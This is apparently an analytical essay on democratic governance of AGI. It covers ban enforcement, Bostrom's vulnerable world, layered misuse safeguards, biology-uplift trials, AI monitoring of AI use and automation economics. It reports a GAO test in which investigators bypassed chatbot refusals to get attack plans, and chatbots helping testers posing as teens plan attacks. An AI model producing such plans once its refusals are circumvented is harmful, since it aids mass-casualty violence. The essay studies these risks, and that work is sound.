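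A month before the essay on pace, Landemore made a separate proposal in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* for a world constitution for AI, which would set out what people want the technology to do and never do. Because time may be short, companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months. Online deliberation would improve the draft, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not be enforceable in court, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Lazar and Pascal's objection applies to the fast first stage, since the companies would control the consultation. This is partly why Landemore would have the United Nations convene the final assembly.

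### Objections to a ban

Friederich objects that a ban would be hard to define precisely and intrusive to enforce, and that other countries might continue developing AGI.

If a law banned "AGI" without defining it, judges would have to decide what counts, and experts disagree about that. OpenAI's president thinks his company has already reached it. Aguirre's cap on computing power would give inspectors a number they can measure, but the number would need regular revision. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over three years they could match a system at the cap with a tenth of the computing power. Lawmakers could set the cap low to leave a margin, though this would forbid some harmless systems. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, since they forbid some safe driving, but they still save lives.

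Enforcement would be least intrusive while advanced AI needs enormous data centres, because inspectors could monitor buildings and chip sales and leave private citizens alone. As the necessary computing power fell, they would have to inspect ever smaller facilities, and would eventually face the problems with nonproliferation that worry Kapoor and Narayanan. Such a ban is therefore better suited to delaying AGI than to preventing it permanently. The delay helps only if governments use it to build safeguards, since otherwise the same danger arrives later.

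The hardest objection to answer is that other countries may continue developing AGI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common arguments against a slowdown, the complaint that "some countries are large, scary, and hard to talk to". Aguirre agrees that stopping alone is too risky for anyone in a race. A democracy that gave up AGI while a dictatorship did not would protect its citizens from their own government but expose them to a foreign one. A worldwide ban would also increase the reward for cheating, because a country that secretly broke it might have the only AGI in the world.

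Governments have made agreements work despite similar problems. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) compares companies' voluntary pledges on AI with early promises to protect the ozone layer. In Tang's account, managers switched refrigerants only after an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set a date for phasing out the old ones. But manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and nobody has a substitute for AGI that offers the same military advantage.

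International bodies for AI are still mostly for discussion. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that all 193 UN members promised closer cooperation on AI in 2024 and that the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for governments in 2025. The panel and forum are meant to assess evidence and build agreement, but enforcing a ban would also require inspectors and penalties.

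But a plan to build AGI slowly and safely would also need agreed international limits, inspections and a way to deal with countries that cheat. A country that pauses for a year of testing loses its lead if its rivals do not pause, and Friederich's symbiotic AGI would protect people poorly if another country built an obedient one. A ban may be simpler to verify, since inspectors would only have to detect a training run above the cap, whereas a safety standard would require them to judge whether a system was safe. The difficulty of international enforcement is therefore a reason to doubt both plans, and it is an argument for building AGI only if one is willing to do so without such an agreement.

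### A majority can approve AGI and be wrong

Public consent would make the decision to build AGI more legitimate without making the AGI safer. Lazar and Pascal think AGI could end democracy even if voters had approved it and engineers had made it controllable. If it governed better than people, citizens would have good reasons to let it carry out rules, then choose which problems to tackle, and finally set society's priorities. This might happen without a second vote, leaving people ruled by a system they had approved only as a tool. Citizens could keep an off switch throughout and never use it. Lazar and Pascal note that, over decades of automation, people have proved bad at supervising machines and stepping in at critical moments.

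A majority can also be wrong to refuse AGI, since people could die for lack of a medicine that AI would have designed. But voters can usually reverse a refusal at the next election, unless another country has used AGI to dominate them in the meantime. They may be unable to reverse an approval once the economy and the army depend on AGI. This difference favours waiting when the evidence is unclear. A parliament could also approve AGI in stages, with each permission expiring unless members voted to renew it. Parliament could realistically let a permission expire only while the country could still manage without the systems it covered.

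## Can a democracy prevent misuse without mass surveillance?

A government that never abuses AGI may still fail to stop other people from abusing it. If powerful AI is widely available, a terrorist group or a lone scientist might use it to kill on a scale that once required an army, and checks on government power would not prevent this. The state could try to watch everyone closely enough to catch such people in time, but that surveillance might itself create a dystopia.

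### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one mostly by luck.

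Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea, and he could not have warned them without revealing it. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

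Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

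Most of the usual remedies would fail against a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently destructive technology needs very few users. Controlling materials works only if the materials are rare. The remaining option is to catch people while they are still preparing an attack.

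Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output to run worldwide. A government might have only hours or days between the discovery of a black ball and its first use, so it would need to build the system in advance. Bostrom accepts that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on.

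One country's restraint might not be enough either. If a single use of a technology could kill billions, every country would have to prevent it, and a democracy whose constitution protected privacy would endanger all the others. The other countries might then press it to watch its citizens. Bostrom calls this danger one reason to build a mass surveillance system, to be weighed against the risk of oppression, but he does not conclude that governments should build one.

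### Replies to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making this kind of disaster steadily easier, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. The history of nuclear weapons gives him some support, since only nine states have them and no terrorist group is known to have had one. But the difficulty of enriching uranium explains much of that record. AGI could supply expertise, and a lack of expertise may be much easier to overcome than a lack of enriched uranium.

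Universal surveillance would also flag many innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state watches a billion people, 100 of whom are planning mass murder. If its system catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent people, it will flag about a million innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that if attacks had already destroyed a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 100,000.

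Narrower monitoring works much better if every plotter has to go through the same few suppliers. If all 100 plotters had to buy something from companies with 100,000 customers between them, the same error rate would flag only about 100 innocent people, and nobody else would be monitored. Bostrom's suggestions include having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines, and having some laboratories run background checks on their staff. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports a similar idea, that the law could require AI companies to know who their customers are, as banks must.

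Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time. They are still the most promising reply to his dilemma, because they let a democracy monitor a dangerous activity without monitoring the whole population. They work only while that activity is unusual. A government can monitor everyone who buys specialised laboratory supplies, but in the world of easy bombs, where the materials are as common as window glass, it would have to monitor nearly everyone.

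### Why one good barrier is not enough

Suppose a billion people use an AI system and one in ten million of them attempts mass harm in a given year. That makes 100 attempts. If the system's safeguards stop 99% of them, one attempt a year succeeds on average, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Adding a second barrier can remove most of the danger, even if some people get past it. If the second barrier, such as a supplier that checks orders, stops 90% of the people who get past the first, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the yearly chance of at least one success falls to about 10% (1 − 0.999^100).

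This works only if the barriers are independent, meaning that a person who has fooled the AI system is no more likely than anyone else to fool the supplier. If the supplier screened its orders with the same AI model, the same trick might defeat both. Even barriers that share no technology may not be independent, because someone skilled enough to get past one may be good at getting past others.

Persistence matters too. A barrier that stops 99% of attempts stops only about 90% of people if each of them can try ten times.

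| Safeguards | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier that stops 99% | 1 | 63% |
| A second, independent barrier that stops 90% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Two barriers, but half of those who beat the first automatically beat the second | 0.55 | 42% |
| Two independent barriers, but everyone gets ten tries at the first | 0.96 | 62% |

Even the best result in the table covers only one year. At the same rate, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be 63%, so a democracy would have to keep adding or improving barriers.

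### How much AI helps with biology

The calculation treats everyone who gets past the barriers as able to cause mass harm, which is doubtful. Most people who wanted to make a biological weapon would fail with or without AI. Researchers have tested how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 who could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

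The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result rules out a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but not a moderate one. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

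AI made far more difference on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people with more practice at using AI might have gained more.

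One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire only through practice. Research from late 2026 suggests that this is only part of the answer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice much more often. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a weak protection in any case. A trial of 2025 models is therefore poor evidence about the models of December 2026, and even poorer evidence about AGI.

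Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, points out that AI can help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. Such people are much rarer than novices but start much closer to success. The evidence on them is mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials, including a 2024 study of 30 experts in which Anthropic's Claude 3 made no significant difference and a later controlled trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as well as those without it. The trials used different tasks, so their results can't be compared to measure how fast the danger is growing.

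In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

### Getting past the safeguards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two were for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. Every system's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing to answer or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with well-known techniques. They checked the plans through their own research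 and surveillance and by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander.

The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the AI added. GAO says that the information was not new, and that the systems assembled in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the test only once with each system. The companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards. A bomb or a damaged substation would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

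The test does show that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail against someone who keeps trying. That makes it hard to believe that refusals alone stop 99% of determined people. An earlier test suggests that some chatbots help even people who don't keep trying. Researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped in more than half of their responses, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

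### When anyone can download the model

A company's filters and account suspensions protect only against people who use its service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, and no company sees what they ask it. Even perfect safeguards on the leading models would therefore delay misuse of a dangerous ability only until open-weight models caught up. Kapoor and Narayanan put that lag at a few months, but their estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology could be wider or narrower.

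Developers often judge a new model by how much it adds to the help people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trial comparing how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result. The comparison makes sense for a single release, but small additions can accumulate. If each new model gave 10% more help than the one before, ten releases would multiply the help by about 2.6, even though no single developer had increased the danger much.

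### Warning the government first

Restriction looks most attractive when only a few developers have a dangerous ability and they cooperate with the authorities. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards by mid-2027.

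Early warning gives defenders time to act before attackers know where to look. In this case, it helped that a replacement for the weak cryptography already existed. But a population's immunity would have no ready replacement if an AI system found a way to make a deadlier virus.

Secrecy is also unlikely to last, because two companies made the discovery separately and others can probably make it too. Szilard faced the same problem in Bostrom's story. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

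Telling the government about a weakness in widely used encryption before telling the public is also risky. The US National Security Agency both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and such a weakness would help it spy. Officials who learn of the weakness early therefore have a reason to keep it secret for longer than public safety requires. A court or an independent body could set the deadline for telling the public instead of those officials.

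### Spreading AI or restricting it

Restricting AI makes misuse harder but leaves the most powerful systems with a small group, which could use them to dominate everyone else. Spreading AI reduces that risk but gives more people the means to do harm. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) sets out steps for the gradual route mentioned in his earlier essay, in which no new generation of AI can overpower all the copies of the last. Developers would first give everyone a personal AI assistant that was clever but well short of superintelligence. They would then share one small improvement at a time until everyone had a superintelligence. A developer that kept the latest version to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

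Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of solving the problem of developers who refuse to share. He doubts the plan would help with misuse. If attacking is easier than defending, a malicious person with a personal superintelligence could do catastrophic damage. In the earlier example, a hundred malicious people would have one.

Like a pause in AI development, the plan would need a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules. Dickens thinks it would be no easier than a pause, which he prefers.

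Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful about wide access. His *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes several ways AI could turn out badly and notes that a remedy for one can worsen another. He would limit restrictions to specific, measurable risks because he is particularly worried about a few people gaining control.

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Companies neglect security partly because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell better than repairs. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can have both new features and repairs. AI may also make it practical to prove mathematically that widely used software behaves as intended. A small hospital that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night.

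He accepts that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do, so the transition could be dangerous even if defenders eventually win, especially for places such as village clinics that cannot afford early protection.

Barak is less sure about biology. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials and equipment as well as information, and has to avoid detection while obtaining them. But Barak thinks information is a bigger obstacle for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, and that open models will eventually remove it. He therefore sees refusals as a way to "buy time" for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and the screening of DNA orders.

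More generally, he suggests that defenders will have the advantage if they control much more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. This is more convincing for software than for disease. An AI system might design a vaccine within a day of an outbreak, but factories would still have to make it and nurses would have to give it to millions of people.

One of Barak's scenarios shows how a limited attack could lead to a far larger disaster. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic harm. The US government panics and reserves all new models for national security and for research inside the AI companies. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, and eventually one believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The scenario is speculative, but it gives a democracy good reason to decide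 before an attack which restrictions it would accept and for how long.

### Watching AI instead of people

AI could also make surveillance less intrusive. Barak proposes that AI systems monitor how people use other AI systems. The monitors would follow precise rules about what they may report. They would delete data after a fixed time, and no human could read the data. Unlike a human inspector, an AI monitor can have its memory erased after every check.

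Monitoring can also deter attackers, who risk nothing if a failed attempt only brings a refusal. Barak gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer who might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but not if the attempt might expose the whole plan. In the earlier calculation, someone who could try ten times had a 9.6% chance of getting past a barrier that stops 99% of attempts. If every failed attempt also carried a 20% chance of arrest, the chance of success would fall to 4.3%.

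The main danger is that the rules will expand to cover more kinds of activity. A system that reports people who ask for help with biological weapons could, after a change to its instructions, report people who ask for help organising a strike. If citizens come to use AI for most of their work, letters and private worries, monitoring their use of AI will be almost the same as monitoring their lives. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that it cannot operate without the permission of several independent bodies, and so that officials see only what they need. He considers this technically possible but does not say how likely it is. Such a design would protect people best if one of those bodies were a court that the government could not easily replace.

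Existing law offers only partial protection. Barak argues that the laws limiting government power do not account for what AI can do, such as identifying people from anonymous data. An earlier GAO report, also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found gaps in the privacy guidance that US federal agencies follow when they use AI.

Courts can still stop a system they consider unlawful. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project describes a Dutch programme that tried to predict who would commit fraud. Officials used it only in poor areas where many immigrants lived. A Dutch court ruled that the programme violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights because it collected too much data for reasons that were too vague. The ruling came after officials had used the system on people, and was possible only because somebody knew about it and could challenge it. A secret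 programme to catch terrorists would be much harder to challenge in court.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a larger laboratory trial that uses current models and includes people with some scientific training. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

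Governments could also measure whether barriers are independent. Testers could try to get through the whole sequence, from the chatbot to the supplier, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. If the people who fooled the chatbot were also unusually good at fooling the supplier, the country would be less safe than the separate tests implied. As a third measurement, governments could compare the delay before open-weight models gain a dangerous ability with the time it takes to build a defence against it.

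On present evidence, a democracy can probably keep the risk of mass killing by private individuals low without watching everyone, because biological weapons still require materials, equipment and skill that most people lack. If a discovery let people cause the same harm with things they already had at home, monitoring suppliers would no longer help. Unless a defence such as a fast vaccine was ready, the government would then face Bostrom's choice between universal surveillance and repeated disasters.

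## Would citizens keep a share of the wealth once their labour is not needed?

An economy run by AGI could produce enough to keep everyone comfortable without work, but citizens could not necessarily rely on getting a share. Employers who need workers have to pay them even if the government dislikes them, whereas people who live on state payments can lose their income whenever the law changes.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

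*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which all work consists of small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, although people find it easy. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing power, and people keep the rest.

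Automation helps workers at first. The tasks depend on one another, so a firm that saves money by automating its accounting still needs someone to drive its lorries, and it can afford to pay the driver more. But wages stay high only while the economy has enough capital, such as machines and computers, to do all the automatable tasks without human help. The model measures capital in units that each do as much of an automated task as one worker. Capital per worker has to exceed Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If machines can do 80% of tasks, the threshold is 4 units per worker. At 90% it is 9, and at 99% it is 99.

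If automation outpaces investment, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition pushes everyone's wages down to the cost of using a machine. With Korinek and Suh's figures, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse however much the country invests.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
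| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks at once and the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

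Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario after wages collapse. A country's economy could therefore grow about nine times as fast as it does now while its workers earn less than before.

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 without much confidence. A permanent collapse also requires machines that can do physical work. If AGI could do only intellectual work, the result would be more like the scenario with a bout of automation, in which wages recover because plumbers and nurses still do tasks that machines can't. The recovery would end once robots could do those tasks too.

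Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of, the shortage holds back investment, and workers eventually lose their scarcity value even under business as usual. A society can counter this by reserving some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything.

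Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists other reasons why people might still pay for human work. Patients may want a therapist who has felt pain, and football fans may not care how well a robot can play. He expects many of these niches to shrink as people get used to machines. He also answers economists who say that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but does not determine its size. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, but engines destroyed most of the economic value of horses.

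### The labour share so far

The labour share, the part of national income that people earn by working, was falling in the United States long before modern AI. Autor and Kausik (2026) report in *Resolving the automation paradox* that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Economists have blamed technology, globalisation, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. In the 11 other industrialised countries Autor and Kausik studied, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021.

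Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If output per worker triples, workers lose only if their share drops below a third of what it was. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced it also raised output. They think further automation would raise average wages in all 12 countries they studied. But their estimate assumes competitive markets and is based on economies that needed much human labour. If the labour share fell to zero, wages would also be zero, however large the economy became.

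There is limited evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* cites a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found signs of harm to early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, but not to experienced workers. The paper also warns that workers may wait a long time to benefit from new technology. During the first industrial revolution, real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly.

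Average pay would be a poor warning sign that citizens were losing their income from work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that total labour income can shrink because fewer people have jobs, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A government could detect the loss better by tracking total earnings per adult, including adults who earn nothing.

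### What sharing would cost

If AGI tripled a country's output from 100 to 300 while the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, workers' total income would fall from 60 to 15, while capital owners' income would rise from 40 to 285.

To bring workers' income back to 60, the government has to raise 45, or 16% of capital income. The owners keep 240, six times what they had before. To restore workers' old 60% share, now worth 180, the government has to raise 165, or 58% of capital income. The owners then keep 120, and both groups have three times their original income.

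Output growth greatly affects the cost of restoring workers' old income, but not the cost of restoring their old share.

| Output after AGI (100 before) | Tax on capital income to restore workers' old income | Tax on capital income to restore workers' old share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 58% |
| 150 | 37% | 58% |
| 300 | 16% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 58% |

When Korinek writes that a "small sliver" of the extra output could compensate workers, he means replacing their lost income, which is cheaper than preserving their share of the economy. In a fast-growing economy he is right, and nobody would have to be worse off than before. But if workers got back only their old income, their share would fall from 60% to 20% as output grew from 100 to 300, and to 6% at an output of 1,000. If money buys political influence, they would lose most of theirs even though their living standards had not fallen.

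The calculation also assumes that a tax on capital does not shrink the economy. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how economists at the International Monetary Fund used data on British households to model a 15% tax on capital income. In the model, households lost more than twice as much income as the tax raised. At that ratio, raising 45 would cost the imaginary country more than 90, leaving output somewhat below 210. That is still about double the output before AGI, but the tax rate would have to be higher because there would be less income to tax.

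No existing tax system would automatically give citizens a share of the wealth if their labour were no longer needed. According to Dorrell, taxes on employment provided just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom, so revenue would fall just as more people needed help. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation much milder than this would affect European budgets at present tax rates. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%.

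Governments collect more money in this scenario, but their deficits before interest payments still rise by nearly 1% of the economy. This is because income moves from wages to capital, which European countries tax more lightly, and people want better health care and education as they get richer. If governments keep public services as they are, deficits fall by 1.5% of the economy. Services could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. Growth pays for the welfare state only if legislators raise taxes or let public services fall behind the rest of the economy.

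Cash benefits could fall behind economic growth without anyone deciding that they should. Bastani and colleagues point out that benefits tied to prices or wages grow more slowly than the economy. In the imaginary country, a pension tied to prices would buy the same as before while output tripled, and a pension tied to wages would collapse as wages did. Legislators could prevent this by tying benefits to national income before the change began.

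### Why the people in charge might stop sharing

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that owners would accept a 16% tax for long, even one that leaves them six times richer. Most states in the past 5,000 years have been dictatorships, and democracy has been common for only about 200 years. Garfinkel draws on a theory of Acemoglu and Robinson's to explain the change. In farming societies the rich owned land, which a poor majority could seize and divide. Factories are much harder to divide without ruining them, and their owners benefit when taxes pay for schools. Industry therefore made democracy less of a threat to elites, and it made refusing democracy riskier because mass protest became easier.

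Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both changes. It would weaken protests and strikes, and it would give elites more to fear from voters, because most people would live on welfare payments and could vote themselves larger ones without disrupting production. The rich also could not easily argue that they had earned their wealth through work. He gives about a four in five chance that, if people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, a substantially smaller proportion of them will live in democracies than today. He has since said that he did not work this figure out rigorously.

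The theory explains why elites gave people the vote. In an existing democracy, an elite would have to take the vote away, which is harder while courts, parties and soldiers are still loyal to the constitution. Garfinkel's argument is therefore more worrying for countries that are not yet democracies, and for the distant future, than for the first years of AGI in an established democracy.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect trouble sooner. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has little reason to invest in them, and they extend the argument to companies. Reserving jobs for people would not solve the problem, because even though parents may want human teachers for their children, somebody still has to pay for the schools.

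Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to provide a similar share in other democracies, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

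In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes an even worse outcome, which he considers unlikely but possible. He identifies three "amplifiers" that could turn automation into a political disaster.

Economic concentration is one way citizens could lose their share of the wealth. In this scenario, a government trying to win a race with foreign rivals exempts its AI companies from ordinary regulation and helps them raise money cheaply. They buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and logistics firms. Other businesses dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, after which the AI companies can raise prices and take most of the profit. When income tax revenue falls, the government has to negotiate a replacement tax with these companies. The tax is meant to protect citizens, but it could increase the companies' power by giving them a say in how the money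 is spent.

Citizens are also more likely to lose their share of the wealth if rich and poor no longer depend on each other. Feudal lords were brutal, but they needed peasants to grow their food and servants to run their estates, whereas a rich family with robots might need nobody. Carvalho imagines one that converts its car factory to make robots, which then farm its land and do its housework. The family no longer sells cars, hires staff or buys food, so the government has no sales, wages or profits to tax. The government could still tax the land and the robots, so the scenario is a good argument for taxing property as well as income, but it doesn't show that the rich would escape taxation altogether.

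The remaining amplifier is a collapse in people's abilities. In 2023 a Google DeepMind system outperformed 85% of the people in coding competitions. Carvalho suggests that such news could discourage students from learning to code, so that the same system would beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Young people also learn from colleagues and neighbours, so the decline could spread. If it did, the economy might shrink, and the tax needed to support people would be closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

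Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, may underestimate how cheap generosity could become. At an output of 1,000, the owners of capital could restore everyone's old income by giving up about 1% of their own. Many people would probably give up that much to prevent mass poverty, even with no selfish reason to do so. Carvalho replies, in effect, that an elite living apart from everyone else would lose its sympathy for them. Even if he is wrong, citizens who depended on generosity could not insist on receiving it, and their restored income would be a far smaller share of output than they had before.

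### What oil states can show

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work. These countries are the nearest real test of the fear that a government will neglect people it does not need to tax.

Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. He also found that oil increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, is associated with violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

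Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the link between oil and dictatorship. Many earlier studies compared countries with each other over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but the two countries differ in many other ways. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) instead tracked each country as its dependence on oil and minerals changed. They found no association between this dependence and the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it. In the version published in 2011, they argue that lasting differences between countries, which earlier studies failed to account for, may explain the apparent link.

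Andersen and Ross replied that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the money from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and the revenue began to help rulers stay in power. A study that treats two centuries as one period can miss this change. The reply suggests that the effect depends on who receives the money. With AGI, the main danger would be the power of AI companies if they kept most of the profits, or a government that could ignore its taxpayers if the state took most of them.

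None of this shows that a windfall turns democracies into dictatorships. Most of the evidence for a resource curse is about whether windfalls keep existing dictators in power. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the best-known example. Long before it found oil, it was a stable democracy, independent since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. It invests its oil income in a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. A 4% return would be about $12,000 per person a year.

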